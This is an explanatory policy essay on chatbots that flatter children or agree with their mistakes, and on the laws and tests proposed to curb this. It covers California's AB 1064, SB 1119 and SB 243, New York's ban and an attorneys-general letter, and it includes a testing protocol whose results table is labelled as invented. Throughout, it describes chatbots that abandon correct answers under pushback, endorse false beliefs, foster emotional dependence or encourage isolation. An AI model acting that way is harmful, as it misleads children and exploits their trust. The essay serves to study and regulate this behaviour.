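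Some children may leave anyway, and whether full honesty still does more good depends on how many. Suppose children give up 60% of their mistakes when a chatbot corrects all of them, and 30% when it corrects half. If a fifth of the children leave the honest chatbot for one that always agrees, the whole group still gives up 48% of its mistakes, compared with 30% if everyone had stayed with the half-honest one. The half-honest chatbot would do better only if more than half of the children left the honest one. This assumes that the new chatbot does nothing worse than agree. If it also encouraged a lonely teenager to avoid her friends, losing even a few users to it could do more harm than the corrections did good.

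Nobody has measured how many children would stop using a chatbot that corrected them more often. The number probably depends on age, since parents or teachers usually choose what a seven-year-old uses, while a 15-year-old can easily install another app. For teenagers, a company could test this by correcting some users more often than others and recording who comes back, as long as it doesn't treat a high return rate as proof that the chatbot is good for them.

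## Rules for agreeable chatbots used by children

A company whose chatbot corrects children may lose them to a more agreeable rival, but a law can hold every company to the same rule. Parsons (2026), in *Newsom Signs Landmark California Children’s Online Safety Bills Into Law*, similarly says that large technology companies support California's new chatbot law, which limits flattery, because they prefer competitors to work under the same requirements. A year earlier, the legislature had passed a bill against validating children's false beliefs, but the governor vetoed it.

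### California's vetoed bill

AB 1064, a bill by Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, would have barred companies from offering a companion chatbot to anyone under 18 unless it was "not foreseeably capable" of six kinds of behaviour. One was putting "validation of the user's beliefs, preferences, or desires" above factual accuracy or the child's safety (archived in AGORA as *CA AB 1064 September 2025 (Leading Ethical AI Development for Kids Act)*, 2025). Each violation could have cost a company $25,000, and a child who suffered actual harm could have sued.

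This clause nearly describes the chatbot that agrees that whales are fish, but it would apply only if the chatbot could have given the right answer. Otherwise, the chatbot has made an ordinary mistake and has not put validation first.

The "not foreseeably capable" standard was the hard part for companies to meet. If a child makes five false statements a day and a chatbot has a one-in-a-thousand chance of validating each, there is about an 84% chance that it will validate at least one within a year. Any company with many young users can foresee that, so a strict court could have found almost every chatbot in breach.

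Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in October 2025. In his veto message, he warned that the bill's broad restrictions might unintentionally stop minors from using these products at all (California Legislature, *Governor's Veto AB 1064 (Bauer-Kahan)*, 2025). He did not single out the clause on validation. Axios' *California's next AI chatbots fight* (2025) quotes Bauer-Kahan's reply that the bill would still have allowed educational tools.

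The bill's definitions partly support her. A chatbot counted as a companion only if it remembered past conversations to personalise new ones, asked unprompted questions about emotions, and kept up a dialogue about personal matters. A company could therefore have avoided the bill by switching off memory for children, and its chatbot could still have given them false information, such as that whales are fish.

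### From false beliefs to flattery

In January 2026, OpenAI and Common Sense Media, a children's advocacy group that had sponsored AB 1064, proposed putting a chatbot law to California's voters. Their *Parents & Kids Safe AI Act* (2026) would have required independent audits and published safety policies. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1119 (Padilla)* (2026), they halted the effort after child-safety and technology groups criticised it. State legislators then built on the proposal in SB 1119, which Newsom signed on 10 September 2026.

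The rule on agreement changed a good deal along the way.

| Version | What a child's chatbot must not do | Status |
|---|---|---|
| AB 1064, September 2025 | Put validation of beliefs, preferences or desires above accuracy or safety | Vetoed |
| SB 1119, June 2026 | Validate preferences or desires to increase engagement, to an extent likely to impair the child's choices | Replaced before passage |
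| SB 1119, final text | Use praise or flattery out of proportion to the context | Applies from July 2027 |

The June version had already dropped any mention of the child's beliefs or of accuracy. Business groups still objected to its term "excessively sycophantic" as pejorative and subjective, and asked for a ban on specific conduct instead. The final text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026), requires companies to take "reasonable measures" against a list of behaviours, including excessive flattery and encouraging a child to rely on the chatbot for emotional support. This standard is also easier to meet than AB 1064's, because one bad reply does not prove a violation.

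The flattery clause limits how lavish praise can be, but does not require praise to depend on the quality of the child's work. A chatbot could call every poster "nice work" without breaking the rule, and it could agree that whales are fish without flattering the child.

Two of SB 1119's default settings may do more to reduce false agreement, although legislators did not present them that way. Unless a parent changes the settings, the chatbot cannot use earlier conversations and sessions are limited to an hour. Both limits could help because chatbots tend to agree more as they gather information about the user. However, without earlier conversations, a chatbot also can't use its past corrections when a child repeats a mistake.

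### Telling a child that she is talking to AI

SB 243, which Newsom signed the same month he vetoed AB 1064, relies mainly on disclosure. When a company knows that a user is a minor, it must tell the user that they are talking to AI. At least every three hours of continued use, it must also remind them to take a break and that the chatbot is not human. The law's definition excludes standalone voice-activated devices, so it may not cover a smart speaker used by a young child.

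Telling a child that she is talking to an AI does not tell her how accurate it is or whether it formed its own opinion. Half of the Uppsala children thought the AI knew the most, and labelling a reply as AI-generated did not reliably weaken the effect that agreement had on adults. A notice that the chatbot sometimes agrees with people who are wrong would be more relevant, though researchers would have to test whether a seven-year-old understands it.

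A three-hour reminder also comes too late for a child who asks three questions about whales and closes the app. Nobody on the default settings would see it under SB 1119's one-hour limit. SB 1119 replaces the three-hour rule with notices that companies must repeat "periodically" in language suited to children.

SB 1119 deletes SB 243's special duties towards minors and replaces them with duties that begin on 1 July 2027. The deletion has no start date of its own, so it should take effect on 1 January 2027, as most Californian laws signed in 2026 do. Unless legislators fix this, companies will apparently not have to give children break reminders between those dates.

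### Emotional dependence and age

New York's legislators went further on emotional dependence. Levy (2026) reports in *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids* that the state will ban companies from offering minors a dozen kinds of "unsafe AI companion features" from 1 January 2027. Xinhua's *New York signs law to protect children from AI chatbots* (2026) lists building emotional dependency and pretending to be human among the banned features, and gives penalties of up to $25,000. According to Bot Mutiny's *New York Bans Unsafe AI Chatbot Features for Minors* (2026), the ban also protects users whose age a company has not checked and is not limited to products sold as companions.

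Such rules mainly change how kind and attached the chatbot seems. That could affect what preschoolers believe, since they tend to believe the nicer of two speakers. The effect on older children's beliefs may be small, since those who compared the thinking and feeling robots did not prefer to learn from the nicer one. A company could also remove every expression of affection and leave the false agreement in place.

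Rules elsewhere also address harm or dependence. Since February 2025, the European Union's AI Act has prohibited AI systems that exploit people's vulnerability due to age in ways that distort their behaviour and cause, or are likely to cause, significant harm. Encouraging a lonely teenager to cut off her friends might count as significant harm, but leaving a child with a mistaken belief about whales would not. In December 2025, China's internet regulator proposed barring companies from designing human-like chatbots to replace social contact or induce dependence, and requiring them to obtain a guardian's consent before offering minors emotional companionship.

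*AI chatbots and online regulation*, from the British regulator Ofcom, explains that whether the Online Safety Act covers a chatbot depends on the type of service it belongs to. The Act requires covered services to protect children from harmful content, a duty poorly suited to chatbots that agree with a child's wrong answer. According to the news site DIGIT, Ofcom has found that few children question the accuracy of what AI produces, and that 11% of children aged 8 to 17 have used it as someone to talk to or "as a friend".

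A strict age limit removes the chatbot without changing any of the cues children use to decide whether to trust it. Character.AI announced in 2025 that it would bar users under 18. But far more of the children eSafety surveyed used general assistants than companions, so limits on companion apps alone would miss most of the agreement children hear. An age limit also doesn't protect a child who uses her mother's account. SB 1119 leaves more to families by requiring a control that lets parents block access for a child under 16.

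### Testing and outside scrutiny

In December 2025, 42 state attorneys general wrote to 13 companies, including OpenAI, Google, Meta and Character.AI's developer, about "sycophantic and delusional outputs". Their letter is not law, but it addresses more causes of false agreement than the statutes do. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection lists the letter's requests, which include testing models for harmful sycophancy before release, training the people who rate answers to recognise it, and separating safety decisions from revenue decisions.

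Training raters could help because even a weak preference for agreement can grow as the model is trained. The attorneys general also asked companies to notify users who had received harmful sycophantic answers. Of all these measures, notification would most directly improve a child's record of the chatbot's accuracy. If she learned that it had wrongly confirmed her answer about whales, she could count the error against it. But the request covers only potentially harmful answers, and a company might reasonably decide that a mistake about whales isn't harmful.

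SB 1119 requires companies to assess the risk of certain harms to children, such as physical harm or severe emotional harm, before releasing a new or substantially changed chatbot. The listed harms do not include false beliefs. By 2028, companies must also test their controls with representative groups of children and parents, but only to check whether participants can find and use the safety features. Companies could use the same sessions to test whether children believe a chatbot that agrees with their mistakes.

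The law's independent audits will cover companies' measures against flattery, but the public will see only summaries. The first audits are due by 2029. Companies with less than $500 million in annual revenue are exempt until 2032, so a small firm selling an AI friend may go unaudited for years.

The June version would have given outside researchers access to anonymised, combined audit data, but the final text does not. Researchers could have used such data to check whether companies follow their own policies, but not to learn how children respond. To study children's responses, they need to run experiments with the version of the chatbot children use, including its persona. The attorneys general asked companies to let outsiders test models before release and publish the results without prior approval.

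### Measuring validation of falsehoods

Industry groups led by the Computer & Communications Industry Association told California legislators that deciding whether a chatbot puts a user's beliefs above accuracy is "highly subjective". That is often true of a single reply, but a regulator could measure this tendency over many replies by comparing the chatbot's answers to questions that include a child's opinion with its answers to the same questions without it.

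1. Teachers collect mistakes that children of each age commonly make about settled facts. The regulator keeps some of them secret so that companies can't train for the test.
2. Testers ask each question neutrally in the app, using a child's account and the usual persona.
3. In separate conversations, they state the wrong answer as a child would, and then the right one.
4. When the chatbot corrects the wrong answer, they object once without giving a reason.
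5. People who don't know which company made the chatbot mark each reply as confirming, correcting or ignoring the child's claim.

These invented results show how often three chatbots might end up endorsing a wrong answer.

| Chatbot | Asked neutrally | Child gives right answer | Child gives wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4% | 3% | 19% |
| B | 12% | 12% | 13% |
| C | 4% | 15% | 3% |

Chatbot A can answer most questions correctly but drops a correct answer when the child disagrees. Chatbot B lacks the information to answer correctly, and its errors hardly depend on what the child thinks. Chatbot C contradicts the child too readily. All three would fall short of a general duty of accuracy, but AB 1064's clause was aimed at chatbots like A. Replies that ignore a child's mistaken claim should be counted separately, because a chatbot that responds only with a whale's lifespan has not endorsed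 the mistake, but the child may think it has.

A regulator would also have to limit how often a chatbot may agree with a mistake, since no test can show that it never does. If a chatbot corrects 59 out of 59 randomly chosen mistakes, the regulator can be 95% confident that it fails less than 5% of the time. Showing a failure rate below 1% with the same confidence would require it to correct 299 out of 299. Companies can afford to run thousands of these tests. They should repeat them after every update, because an update can make a chatbot sycophantic, as one did to OpenAI's GPT-4o.

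Answers about settled facts are the easiest to test and probably the least harmful to get wrong. For quarrels, testers could borrow the two-sided method from ELEPHANT and describe the same events once from a girl's side and once from her brother's. This wouldn't work as well for a teenager who says nobody likes her, because testers would have no other side of the story to describe.

### Objections

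The same industry groups asked whether a chatbot would have to tell a seven-year-old that Santa isn't real, or "coldly" tell a child that her sick parent will die. The second example is weak, since the chatbot can't know whether the parent will die and can kindly say that it doesn't know. The Santa example is harder. If a child asks whether Santa is real, the chatbot can suggest that she talk to her parents, without confirming or denying it. But if she says that he is coming tonight, an ordinary friendly reply endorses a false belief. A workable rule would exempt stories, games and family customs.

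Over-correction is a more serious risk. A company that fears fines for confirming children's mistakes might train its chatbot to object whenever it is unsure, and young children often give up correct answers when somebody disagrees. Suppose a child is right in 80 of 100 statements, and a new rule cuts the share of her mistakes that a chatbot confirms from 50% to 5%. That prevents 9 false confirmations. If the chatbot also contradicts 5% of her true statements instead of 1%, it adds about 3 false corrections. If both errors count equally, the rule would do more harm than good only when the rate of false corrections rose by more than about 11 percentage points. Regulators should therefore limit the rates of both false confirmations and false corrections.

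In the United States, companies may argue that such rules violate the First Amendment right to free speech. The American Innovators Network, which represents startups, made that argument against SB 1119's ban on excessive sycophancy, saying its vagueness invited censorship. The committee's staff replied that a chatbot's words are not clearly human speech. A federal judge in Florida rejected Character.AI's free-speech defence at an early stage of a case, but the parties settled, and higher courts have yet to decide the question. A rule that a chatbot's answer must not change with the child's opinion may be easier to defend than one requiring true answers, because officials would not have to decide what is true. Lawyers could still argue that such a rule dictates what a company's product may express.

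Companies might also respond by barring children from their chatbots. The industry groups predicted that students would lose tutoring and translation tools under AB 1064, and Business Council of New York State's *S.9051 (Gonzalez) / A.10379A (Bores)* objected that an earlier version of New York's bill covered reading and accessibility apps. The final version exempts some research and assistance tools, but only if they cannot respond on other topics. Internet Matters' *Me, myself & AI* (2025) describes children, especially vulnerable ones, who use chatbots as companions, some because they have nobody else to talk to. Closing such a child's account may keep her from being misled by a chatbot that always agrees, but it may also take away company that benefits her.

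It is uncertain how many companies will withdraw, and those that predict it have an interest in avoiding regulation. OpenAI supported SB 1119, which suggests that it would accept limits on flattery, though not necessarily a duty like the one in AB 1064. In JCOTS's *Supplementary Report* (2026), Virginia's legislative advisers recommend reviewing the effects of chatbot laws after they pass. New York and California could begin by counting the services that close to minors in 2027 and asking the children who used them what they used instead.
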